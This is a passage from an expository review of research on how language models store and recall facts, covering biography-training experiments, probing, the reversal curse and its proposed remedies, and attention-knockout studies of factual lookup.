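| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with sentences in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five rewordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

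Varying the order of sentences seems to matter at least as much as varying their wording, since shuffling unchanged sentences helped more than rewording them in the table. A single shuffle did not help, because each person's biography still had only one order. This work is usually summarized as showing that models need to see a fact in varied wording, which leaves out the effect of order.

### Where the model keeps an attribute

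To find out why variety helps, Allen-Zhu and Li used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. They ran the model on a biography and took the last layer's vector at six points, one just before each detail. They then used probes to predict all six details from each vector.

In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was correct about 2% of the time at every early point and almost 100% of the time at the word immediately before the employer's name. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could extract all six details almost perfectly at the first point, before any of them had appeared.

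A model that always sees the details in the same order can predict Anya's employer without linking her name alone to Meta. It can learn that a person with this name, this birthday and this degree works at Meta. All the earlier text then becomes the cue for the fact, and a question that gives only the name doesn't match it. Thomson and Tulving's students had similar trouble when the test cue differed from the one they had studied with. Shuffling weakens the links between neighbouring details, because the name is the only detail that always comes before the employer. This also explains why the model did best on birth dates in the unshuffled biographies, where they came straight after the name. But it still got two-thirds of them wrong, so position can't be the whole explanation.

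The unwanted links returned when some details stayed in a fixed order. In one dataset, the employer always came before the work city, although other sentences moved around. The probe predicted the work city much better after the employer had appeared. Similarly, a network that reads in both directions, like Google's BERT, learned to fill in "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA" instead of from the person's name.

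A second kind of probe was given only the person's name, and its accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions across the datasets. Both tests measure much the same thing, whether the name alone is enough to bring out the detail, so the match explains less about the failures than Allen-Zhu and Li suggest. The first kind of probe is more informative because it shows predictions of a fact from a single model improving from near-guessing to near-certainty as the familiar text builds up. A probe can miss information that is present in a more complicated form, so the researchers also let it adjust the network's main layers slightly, which made no significant difference.

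### Help from other people's biographies and from early questions

Varied biographies of some people can help a model answer questions about others who have only one biography each. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, to the training data, with five varied biographies each. They left the original group with one biography each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

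This changes the varied-wording explanation, because a model can learn to recall a fact it has read in only one form if it has read similar facts about other people in many forms. Variety seems to teach the model a general way of attaching details to names. But the effect is limited. When the researchers replaced the celebrity biographies with a general collection of Wikipedia articles and books, the model's English improved, but it still recalled the remaining biographies poorly.

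Mixing questions into pretraining had a similar effect. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new model on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people at the same time. With one biography per person, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when the questions came after the biographies. The model first learned the answers to the questions in its training data, then the biographies of the same people, and only later could answer questions about everyone else. They compare this to a student who learns from old exam papers.

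They recommend adding more questions to pretraining, but their own mix was extreme, with four questions for every biography. They point out that StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, made up only 2% of Llama's training text. Still, the web includes both questions and text about celebrities, so ordinary pretraining should already avoid the near-total failure in the first experiment.

### Using a fact that the model can recall

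The 96.6% model was tested only on details that the biographies state outright. The companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), took models that could recall birth dates and majors almost perfectly and fine-tuned them on questions that need one more step. Some questions asked whether a person was born in an even month, and others asked which of two people had the later birth month. For a third type, the paper gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked whose major was luckier.

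Some models learned to answer directly. For others, half of the training examples stated the relevant facts, such as "Communications; Music", before giving the answer. The table shows accuracy on people who did not appear in those examples.

| Question | People in training | Guessing (%) | No written step in training or test (%) | Written step in training only (%) | Written step in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
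| Even birth month? | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 94.2 |
| Even birth month? | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Later birth month? | 10,000 | 54.2 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 87.7 |
| Later birth month? | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Luckier major? | 10,000 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 88.8 |
| Luckier major? | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |

The last row is a clear case of a model failing to use what it knows. The model could state both people's majors and had learned the luckiness ranking, since it compared the majors almost perfectly once it had written them down. When it didn't write them down first, it did little better than guessing. In a larger version of the experiment, a model trained on 2.5 million examples barely did better than chance.

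The errors that remained with a written step came mostly from recalling the wrong fact. Suppose a model writes the correct month with probability $h$, always answers correctly when it does, and otherwise guesses with success rate $g$. Its accuracy would be

$$A=h+(1-h)g.$$

In the even-month task with 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of $0.910+0.090\times0.5=95.5\%$, close to the actual 94.2%.

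Allen-Zhu and Li call these results a fundamental limitation, a description that fits the luckiness task better than the others. The model reached 95.3% accuracy on even months without writing out an intermediate step, so a model can learn to go straight from a name to a property of the stored fact. But it needed examples from tens of thousands of people to learn a rule about 12 months. Fine-tuning the model beforehand to answer simple questions about the facts made little difference.

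Order also mattered within a single detail. A model that could give a full birth date sometimes couldn't give the birth year alone. The biographies put the year after the month and day, so the model had learned to produce it only after them.

Accuracy stayed near zero when the models had to search in reverse, from all six details to the person's first name, even with varied biographies and questions mixed into pretraining. It improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some details came before the name. Rewording and shuffling had not helped, because every version still began with the name.

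Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on the birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies. It could state 99% of the dates. When it had to say directly which of two people was born first, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. It apparently wasn't using the exact dates it knew. They suggest that the difference between the two groups reflects how many relevant examples GPT-4 had seen. A simpler possible explanation is that a rough idea of when someone lived often settles a comparison across 50 years, but rarely one within a decade.

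### New facts in an already trained model

These small networks were trained only on biographies and questions. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, ran a related experiment on Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights that had already undergone ordinary pretraining. The facts were real, taken from a biomedical and an academic database, but so obscure that the models could answer only about 4–6% of the questions beforehand.

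The researchers fine-tuned the models on single facts, for example that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked questions that required combining two facts, such as which drug targets proteins expressed in the embryo. After learning 1,000 facts, the models could state at least 97% of them, but they correctly answered 8–18% of the biomedical questions that combined facts and 5–8% of the academic ones.

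A second type of question asked which item two facts had in common. The models did much better on these, answering 77–98% correctly. These questions are easier because either fact alone gives the final answer.

Models also memorised facts before they could use them. In the first version of the paper, Dai and colleagues report that models trained with LoRA memorised the facts for a chaining question after 10.4 passes on average, and could answer the question after 15.0. With all the weights trained, the averages were 2.4 and 7.9. The lag was about five passes in both cases, but these averages leave out the questions that a model never learned to answer. Final accuracy in those runs was only about 30%, so most facts were still unusable for chaining at the end of training.

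To locate the problem, Dai and colleagues used *self-patching*. They copied the vector that represented the first item in the question, here "embryo", from one layer into another layer of the same model, then let the model finish its computation and checked the answer. They repeated this for every pair of layers after each pass through the training facts.

In the two cases the researchers trace in detail, patching rarely helped before the model had memorised the facts. Once it had, some patches produced the right answer to the chaining question, although the model on its own still got it wrong. With more training, a wider range of patches worked. In the successful case, the range grew until the model needed no patch, while in the other it stopped growing before that point. They argue that training stalls once the model can state the facts, because hardly any error is left to correct.

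Across the whole dataset, the patches that worked best moved a vector into the middle layers from either an earlier or a later layer. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores new facts in the early and late layers, while the model combines facts in the middle layers. The table gives their biomedical results for the Qwen2.5 models, in percent.

| Model | Single facts | Chaining questions | With written reasoning | With a patch from an unrelated fact | With the best patch |
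|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 99.8 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion weights | 99.7 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 7 billion weights | 99.6 | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

The last column probably overstates the benefit of patching. For each question, Dai and colleagues tried every pair of layers and kept the best result, which requires knowing the right answer. A network with 28 layers has 784 pairs, so some successes may be luck, as with pass@16. The unrelated patches also raised accuracy by 7 points, which suggests that part of the gain comes from disturbing the network in almost any way. The first version of the paper includes a fairer test, in which they chose two pairs of layers in advance. Average accuracy on chaining questions across six models still rose from 12.1% to 35.7%, compared with 44.4% for the full search.

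Patching also changes the amount of computation. A late vector moved back to the middle passes through some of the layers twice, and the extra processing might help whatever the vector contains. The revised paper's training method avoids this problem. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for the difference between the item's vector in a middle layer, $h_{\text{mid}}$, and its vector in a later layer, $h_{\text{late}}$:

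$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}}-h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}.$$

The first term is the usual error on the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training treats the later vector as fixed, so the penalty pulls the middle vector towards it. The trained model runs without a patch or extra computation.

With this penalty, accuracy on chaining questions rose by about 95% in relative terms on two Qwen2.5 models and by about 20% on two Llama 3.2 models, and the models still remembered the single facts. Applying the same penalty to other words or between two late layers had little or no effect. These results from Dai and colleagues are good evidence that a fact's position in the network affects whether the model can use it. But the penalty is only a partial remedy. If the Qwen models started near the 8–11%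 shown in the table, they would still get more than three-quarters of the questions wrong.

Some of those wrong answers may be defensible. Many proteins are expressed in the embryo, and many drugs target one of them, but the scoring accepts only the drug at the end of the sampled chain. A model that names a different drug may have recalled a true fact from pretraining. This could make the gap look larger than it is, although it wouldn't explain why moving a vector produces the expected answer.

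### Varied text at larger scale

Allen-Zhu and Li report in later notes to their first paper that the biography results held with up to 20 million people and models of 1 billion weights. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, tested the idea on Qwen 2 1.5B, a model already trained on ordinary text. They continued its pretraining on 1,000 invented biographies and measured how often it got the first token of an answer right.

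In this model, accuracy on questions rose as the model memorized the biographies, even when each person had only one, but it rose much further with three paraphrases. The failure that Allen-Zhu and Li saw after training on single biographies was therefore milder here. One likely reason is that ordinary pretraining had already exposed the model to many varied biographies of real people, which would be another instance of the celebrity effect.

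Zhu and colleagues also propose changing only a document's formatting, for example by putting it in quotation marks or altering the spacing, and report that this helps. Since these changes keep the same words in the same order, part of the benefit of variety may come from making it harder for a model to rely on an exact string of text.

Variety can also slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny networks on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of tokens placed in up to nine of ten types of surrounding text. Facts that appeared in more types took longer to learn. Moderate variety worked best when training was short, and high variety worked best when it was long. In some of their setups, very low variety prevented a model from ever recalling a fact in a new context. The models had enough capacity to do this, since networks of the same size could learn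 to, but low variety steered training towards a solution that worked only in familiar contexts.

Developers have since tried rewriting real text for much larger models. *AFCS* (2026) describes a method that generates new training documents from the individual facts in a source, and reports tests with 20 billion tokens of further pretraining. Accuracy on PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions, rose from 23.1% to 29.8% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 29.2% to 37.2% for one with 32 billion. Two other rewriting methods reached 25.7% and 26.4% with the smaller model, and 32.5% and 33.0% with the larger one.

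These gains are much smaller than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6%, as one would expect if the original models had already been trained on many of the facts in several forms. The comparison with the original models, which had no further training, also mixes the effect of rewriting with the effect of training on more text. The lead of 3 to 4 points over the better of the other two methods isolates the effect of rewriting more cleanly, but it may come from omitting fewer facts rather than from greater variety.

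*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) gives some evidence that how well a model learns facts depends on more than how many of them its training text covers. The paper compares long study texts, which a model generates from a source document, with paraphrases and generated questions. The study texts taught the facts better than the questions did, even though the questions covered more of the test answers. The researchers suggest this is because the study texts were more varied, but they didn't test that separately. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports a similar pattern in pretraining on trillions of tokens, where rewriting text in a uniform style brought diminishing returns, although its tests measure general ability, not recall of particular facts.

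None of these larger studies repeats the original experiment, with its invented facts and controlled wording, on a model close to GPT-5's size. *It's All Training* (2026) comes closer to that kind of control by training general-purpose models entirely on synthetic text. It reports that larger models learn more facts and learn them faster, so a network of 124 million weights may not behave like a large one.

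The invented biographies are also unusually uniform: each gives the same six details in similar sentences, and knowing one detail rarely helps predict another. A real article about a band connects its members, city and record label, and other pages repeat those connections in a different order. Training on such text should produce few facts that a model can recite but not recall. Calderon and colleagues' finding that formal wording was no harder overall than casual wording is consistent with this. The biography experiments apply better to facts that appear in one fixed form, such as an entry in a company's records. For public facts, researchers could test the effect of variety by comparing pairs of facts that appear in equally many training documents, one in varied text and the other in near-copies of a single page. If variety matters as it did for the invented people, models should recall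 the fact from varied text more often.

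## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction

Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies always began with the person's name, and models trained on them could not produce the name when given the details. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in large pretrained models at about the same time, and it is now known by the title of their paper, *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" learns to complete "A is" with B, but becomes no more likely to answer A when asked about B.

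### Invented people and real celebrities

In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on short statements about invented people. For 30 people, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A third group of 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the names and descriptions were paired at random, so nothing about a film indicates who directed it.

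The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave exactly the right answer to questions in new wordings.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order (%) | Questions in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to match word for word than a name. That doesn't explain the 0% on the reverse questions about the same people, because those questions ask for names.

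Even when a model answers wrongly, it may assign a higher probability to the correct name than to a random one, so the researchers also compared these two probabilities, drawing the random name from the same data. Across 12 training runs and four model sizes, they found no significant difference. The correct name's average was slightly lower in 11 of the 12 runs. With 30 facts, the test could have missed a small effect, but the results show no sign of one.

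The second experiment used real people. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they then asked for a child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity in at least one of ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. This is a fall from 100%, not from 79% as people often quote, because the second test included only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. Some fall was bound to happen because the pairs were chosen for success on the first question.

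The first experiment is much better evidence about the cause. The researchers knew every sentence that mentioned Daphne Barrington, the good scores in the trained order show that the models had learned from those sentences, and only the direction of the question changed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text put Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name before that of her son, Tom Cruise. Her name is also far rarer than his, so it is a weaker cue. Training to protect people's privacy may have made GPT-4 decline some questions, but it is unlikely to explain the result, because Llama-1 models without such training were also better at naming parents than children. The Llama-1 result doesn't resolve the other two problems. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from the parent-child experiment tentative.

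The curse disappears when the prompt contains the fact. Given a statement in one order and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed the statement correctly 97–100% of the time. Because the name and description are both in the input, attention can match the description in the question to the same words in the statement and retrieve the name beside them. The weights don't need to store a link from this film to its director. Since GPT-3 can reverse a statement in its prompt, the failure comes from what training stored in the weights.

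### Why one order does not train the other

As with Oasis and the Boardwalk, the sentence about Daphne Barrington trains a model in only one direction. The algorithm raises the probability of the film's title by changing the weights so that the vectors computed from her name carry more information about the film. Her name comes before the title, so no update trains the model to predict her name from the title.

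Berglund and colleagues call this kind of update "myopic" because it depends on the current prediction and not on any later need to predict A from B. *DiffER* (2026) similarly describes feed-forward blocks as one-way memories, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a version of this for very small models. In the simplest case, the model is a table of numbers $\Theta$ with one row for each possible input token and one column for each possible output. The probability of answering $y$ after $x$ is

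$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\Theta_{xy}}}{\sum_v e^{\Theta_{xv}}},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. One training step on the pair $(x,y)$, with step size $\eta$, changes the table by

$$\Delta\Theta_{xv}=\eta\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[v=y]-p(v\mid x)\bigr).$$

The bracket is positive for the right answer and negative for every other token. The step changes only row $x$, but the reverse answer depends on row $y$. With 800 tokens and a table that starts at all zeros, the probability of the right answer rises towards 1 in the trained direction and stays at 1/800 in the reverse direction.

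The proof for a one-layer transformer reaches the same result, even when the training data contain other pairs in both orders. The researchers also trained a 24-layer network on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. The network learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but did no better than a uniform guess when tested on those 60 pairs in the order it had not seen.

The proof explains why learning a fact in one direction does not automatically teach a model the reverse, but not why a large model that has read many inverse pairs still fails to apply the pattern to a new one. In the one-layer model it covers, the prediction depends only on the first item, and the token for the relation ("is the parent of" or "is the child of") has no effect. Such a model cannot learn that two relations are inverses, however many examples it sees.

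### Supplying the missing direction

The most direct remedy is to train on reversed text as well. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each passage twice, once normally and once reversed, while keeping chosen strings such as names in their usual order. They report much better results on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation. They argue that the curse persists even in training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. Reverse training fills in the second row of the table. This doesn't require a shared record of the fact, so its success is not evidence that the model has one.

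Changing what the model has to predict also helps. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. Masked diffusion models extend this approach. During training, they restore a random selection of hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so when the A in "A is B" is hidden, they practice producing A from B.

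Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that this is only half an explanation. The reverse question is "B is (blank)", with the items in swapped positions, and practice on one arrangement need not help with the other. In their one-layer model, the contribution of token B at position $j$ to the score for A at position $i$ is

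$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}.$$

$Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A as an answer, regardless of their positions, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from the blank to B's position. Training on "(blank) is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, which can then help the model predict A in "B is (blank)".

Jeon and colleagues tested this with sequences in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital. When asked for the lower-case letter with the order swapped, one-layer diffusion models were right 34–56% of the time, depending on the length of the sequence, while a left-to-right model scored 0%. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the model encoded position. At length 10, it was 11.5% when position information was mixed into the stored evidence, and 43.1% and 99.8% with two methods that let position affect only attention. The formula predicts this pattern. However, the paired letters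 have no relation other than belonging together, so the test does not show how a model learns which statements it may reverse. Jeon and colleagues list this, and the risk of reversing too much, among the limits of their theory.

The third remedy keeps ordinary left-to-right training and never states the reversed fact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add statements that map each item to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They show that in a one-layer model, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest weights, by a particular measure of size. When the model trains only on forward facts, that solution leaves the block of weights from B to A at zero. The identity statements force other blocks to take positive values, and the smallest solution that fits all the data then has the right values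 in the B-to-A block too. The proof is helped by the assumption that the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband", which builds in the knowledge that the relations are inverses.

With Llama 3.2 1B and 100 invented couples, the recipe raised accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" from about zero to about 50%. Plain identity statements didn't work, but a version that included "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did. If the model already represents "Alice's husband" as Bob, training on that sentence is close to training it to answer Alice when given Bob, although the text never states that Bob's wife is Alice. The sentence also teaches models to copy the name after "wife", which led them to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% for single-token names but only 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on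 a training setting called weight decay. These results show that the curse is not an absolute limit of left-to-right models, but the recipe is not yet a practical fix.

### One entry or two

If a remedy works, the model might now store the fact as a single record that either item can retrieve, or as two separate records, one for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigates which of these happens under two kinds of masked training. In the first, a network like BERT fills in blanks using the text on both sides. In the second, masked fine-tuning, an ordinary left-to-right model reads a sentence with blanks followed by the complete sentence, and is trained only on its predictions for the complete sentence. Given "(blank) is B", it has to predict A after it has already seen B.

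The training data included other facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations are reversible. The test facts appeared only in the forward direction. The table shows percent accuracy on reverse questions about the test facts. Models trained with standard next-token prediction scored close to zero.

| Test | BERT-style masking | Masked fine-tuning | First item never hidden |
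|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal (artificial tokens) | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

For the last column, the researchers hid other parts of the sentence during training but never A, the item the forward statement names first, and every success disappeared. They ran a fuller *masking sweep* on Simple Reversal, where each fact is three tokens long. They trained a separate model for each choice of which parts could be hidden, whether the first item (A), the relation, the second item (B) or some combination. With masked fine-tuning, hiding A at least some of the time was necessary and nearly sufficient. With BERT-style masking, hiding A alone was unreliable, and only hiding both A and B worked consistently. The paper doesn't explain that difference.

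The sweep is the paper's best evidence that a model stores the two directions as separate entries. If one record served both directions, learning the forward fact should fill it, and the model should not need separate practice in producing A from B. However, Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that a BERT-style model cannot produce an item it has seen constantly but never had to predict. If training never hides an invented celebrity's name, the model never practices producing that name, which could explain the zero result even if the model had stored the link. This objection applies less to Simple Reversal, which has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, so the same entity should appear as the second item of many other facts, where the model gets practice in producing it.

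The researchers then looked inside the networks. For 20 facts, they recorded the activity in the feed-forward blocks at the point where the model was about to answer, once for the forward question and once for the reverse. They compared the two vectors, $u$ and $v$, by *cosine distance*:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A fact and its reverse stayed far apart in both kinds of model. The researchers also subtracted the vector for a fact from the vector for its reverse, and trained a probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. In the model given masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a change to an unrelated fact. In the BERT-style model, it mostly confused reversals with changes to other facts about the same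 first item. The researchers conclude that both models store the two directions as distinct entries and have no simple, reusable operation for turning one into the other.

The distance between the vectors is weak evidence for this conclusion. The vectors describe the network's activity as it answers, when it is about to produce "Daphne Barrington" for one question and the title of her film for the other. Different inputs and answers should give different vectors even if the fact is stored in one place. A small shared part could also go unnoticed, even if it is what identifies the fact. If two vectors share one component that makes up 5% of each one's squared length, and are otherwise at right angles, their cosine distance is 0.95, close to the value of 1 for vectors completely at right angles.

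The long distances are only weak evidence against a shared entry, although short ones would have been good evidence for it. The probe adds some evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that it can detect only linear patterns, and in an appendix they call the question of separate memories "an implementation debate". They are also inconsistent about the details. In one passage they report more clustering by first item after masked fine-tuning, but in the discussion they report more in the BERT-style model.

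The theory of Jeon and colleagues also has two entries for each fact, one for each item that can serve as the cue. Their $Y_{A,B}$ is shared between "forward" and "reverse" questions, but both of these ask for A given B and differ only in which side of the sentence the blank is on. The direct question, which asks for B given A, uses a different number, $Y_{B,A}$. Masking helps because it trains both entries, and each entry works in either word order because it is shared between them.

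### A failure to recognise one concept in two roles

A single entry for both directions is possible in principle. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard transformers on artificial facts in which each person or relation was a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. The networks saw many pairs in both directions and the test pairs in only one. They learned to reverse the test pairs well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so 1 is perfect. The figures are slightly inflated because they come from the point in training that scored best on the test pairs themselves.

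A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let $u_x$ be the vector for item $x$, whether it appears in the question or as the answer, and let a matrix $W_r$ represent the relation. The score for a forward fact is $u_x^{\top}W_r u_y$. Suppose the model has learned from other pairs that the inverse relation uses the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Then

$$u_y^{\top}W_r^{\top}u_x=u_x^{\top}W_r u_y.$$

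The reverse score is the same number as the forward score, so whatever raises one raises the other. The fixed table in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues lacks this property because nothing ties a token's row to its column. Why their 24-layer network also failed is less clear, since its items were single tokens too. It may have failed because it had only 140 two-way pairs to learn the rule from, while Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities and three million training steps.

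When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy on reversal fell to 0.0% at every depth they tried. They suggest two reasons. One is inconsistency: the network represents a person it reads about in its lower layers and a person it is about to name in its upper layers, and nothing makes these two representations the same. They connect this to the *binding problem*, the question of how a brain or network joins scattered information about one thing into a single concept. The other is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the network holds about others with similar names. If two names produce activity patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in a layer that builds the concept vectors $a$ and $b$, a training step changes $a$ by

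$$\Delta a=-\eta\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\frac{\partial L}{\partial b},$$

where $L$ is the training error. The first term is the update that $a$ needs. The second is an update meant for $b$, and it vanishes only if the two patterns don't overlap.

They tested both ideas by rebuilding the network. First they had it predict the concept's vector instead of its name, so that an entity had the same representation in both roles. The network could then reverse facts to a substantial degree, although it did worse when it was deeper or when more people shared a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps the names' patterns apart improved reversal considerably further. The memory layer alone did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistent representation is the first obstacle.

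These experiments change the representation and observe the resulting change in behaviour, so they provide better evidence about causes than a measured distance between vectors does. They show that binding the two roles together is enough to produce reversal in small artificial networks. They don't establish that commercial models fail at reversal because they lack this binding. The design also depends on knowing in advance where the concept vectors are and on every name belonging to exactly one entity.

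Wang and Sun had already objected that reversed text and masking sidestep the problem, since the two directions "are still not stored as one integrated piece". The masking sweep supports that objection better than the distances do. A more direct test would take a model in which masking has fixed the reversal curse, change only the forward fact, so that Daphne Barrington now directs a different film, and then ask who directed that film. If both directions share one entry, the model should name her, but if they have separate entries, it should fail until it is trained in the reverse direction too. Berglund and colleagues cite a similar editing experiment on ordinary left-to-right models, where changing a fact in one direction did not change it in the other.

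## Measurements inside the network

If training on one word order creates a link that works only from Oasis to the Boardwalk, a model probably answers a question by starting at the name in it and looking up what its weights associate with that name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave the first detailed account of such a lookup in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion. For each model, they used about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (completed with "Apple").

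### How a model looks up a fact

Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it:

$$x_i^{\ell}=x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+m_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the attention block adds, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the feed-forward block adds. Researchers can therefore delete one contribution, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

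They can also block a single connection between two words. Attention gives every earlier position $j$ a score $s_{ij}$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so position $i$ receives nothing from position $j$ at that layer. If the right answer then becomes less likely, the connection was carrying information that the answer depended on. Geva and colleagues call this *attention knockout*. They blocked connections in several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer can pass through the next.

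Stopping the last position from attending to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

To see what the name's vector contained by then, the researchers applied the step that normally converts the final vector into word probabilities. In GPT-2, the top words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. On average, nearly half of a subject's top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Deleting the feed-forward contributions to this vector in ten early layers cut that share by about 88%, while deleting the attention contributions cut it by less than 30%. So in these models,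 the early feed-forward blocks supply most of the information about the subject.

Attention then extracts the attribute that the question asks for. In 68% of GPT-2's statements, the eventual answer was the top word in what at least one attention block added to the last position. In the name's vector at that point, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. When the researchers replaced the name's vector with its version from an earlier layer, extraction became up to 50% less common, which suggests that extraction depends on the earlier gathering of attributes.

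This is good evidence for the order of the steps, but this route is not the only one. When the last position could not attend to the name, an extraction still occurred in 30% of statements. The information may have travelled through another word, or the model may have predicted the answer from the relation alone. Reading vectors as words is also approximate, especially in early layers.

### What later work has revised

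Later studies support the general sequence but differ on which blocks contribute most. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families by removing the output of whole attention or feed-forward blocks. In Qwen-based models, early attention contributed more than the feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject's name, the reverse of what Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2.

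The extraction step varies too. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined questions that chain two facts in six Llama and Pythia models. In all six, feed-forward blocks promoted the output word more often than attention blocks when the model answered correctly. In Llama 2 13B, feed-forward blocks did so in 69% of cases and attention blocks in 29%. In GPT-2, feed-forward blocks had done so in 31% of statements and attention blocks in 68%. The prompts and the models both differ, so it isn't clear which explains the change.

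The lookup also does not show where a fact is stored. Geva and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Hase and others changed a model's facts by editing weights outside the layers that localisation methods had identified. Knockout identifies the parts of the network that a particular answer depends on, but other parts may also be able to supply that answer.

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results do not show how often each step fails. They do suggest where errors could arise: the early layers may gather too little information at the name, attention may extract the wrong attribute, or the right attribute may arrive too late to be used.

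### Familiar names with too little behind them

In the reverse Oasis question, the lookup starts from "the Boardwalk club". If the model was trained only on the link from band to club, the early layers may gather nothing useful there. Similarly, models trained on the invented biographies failed questions about an attribute when it could not be read from their vectors for the name alone.

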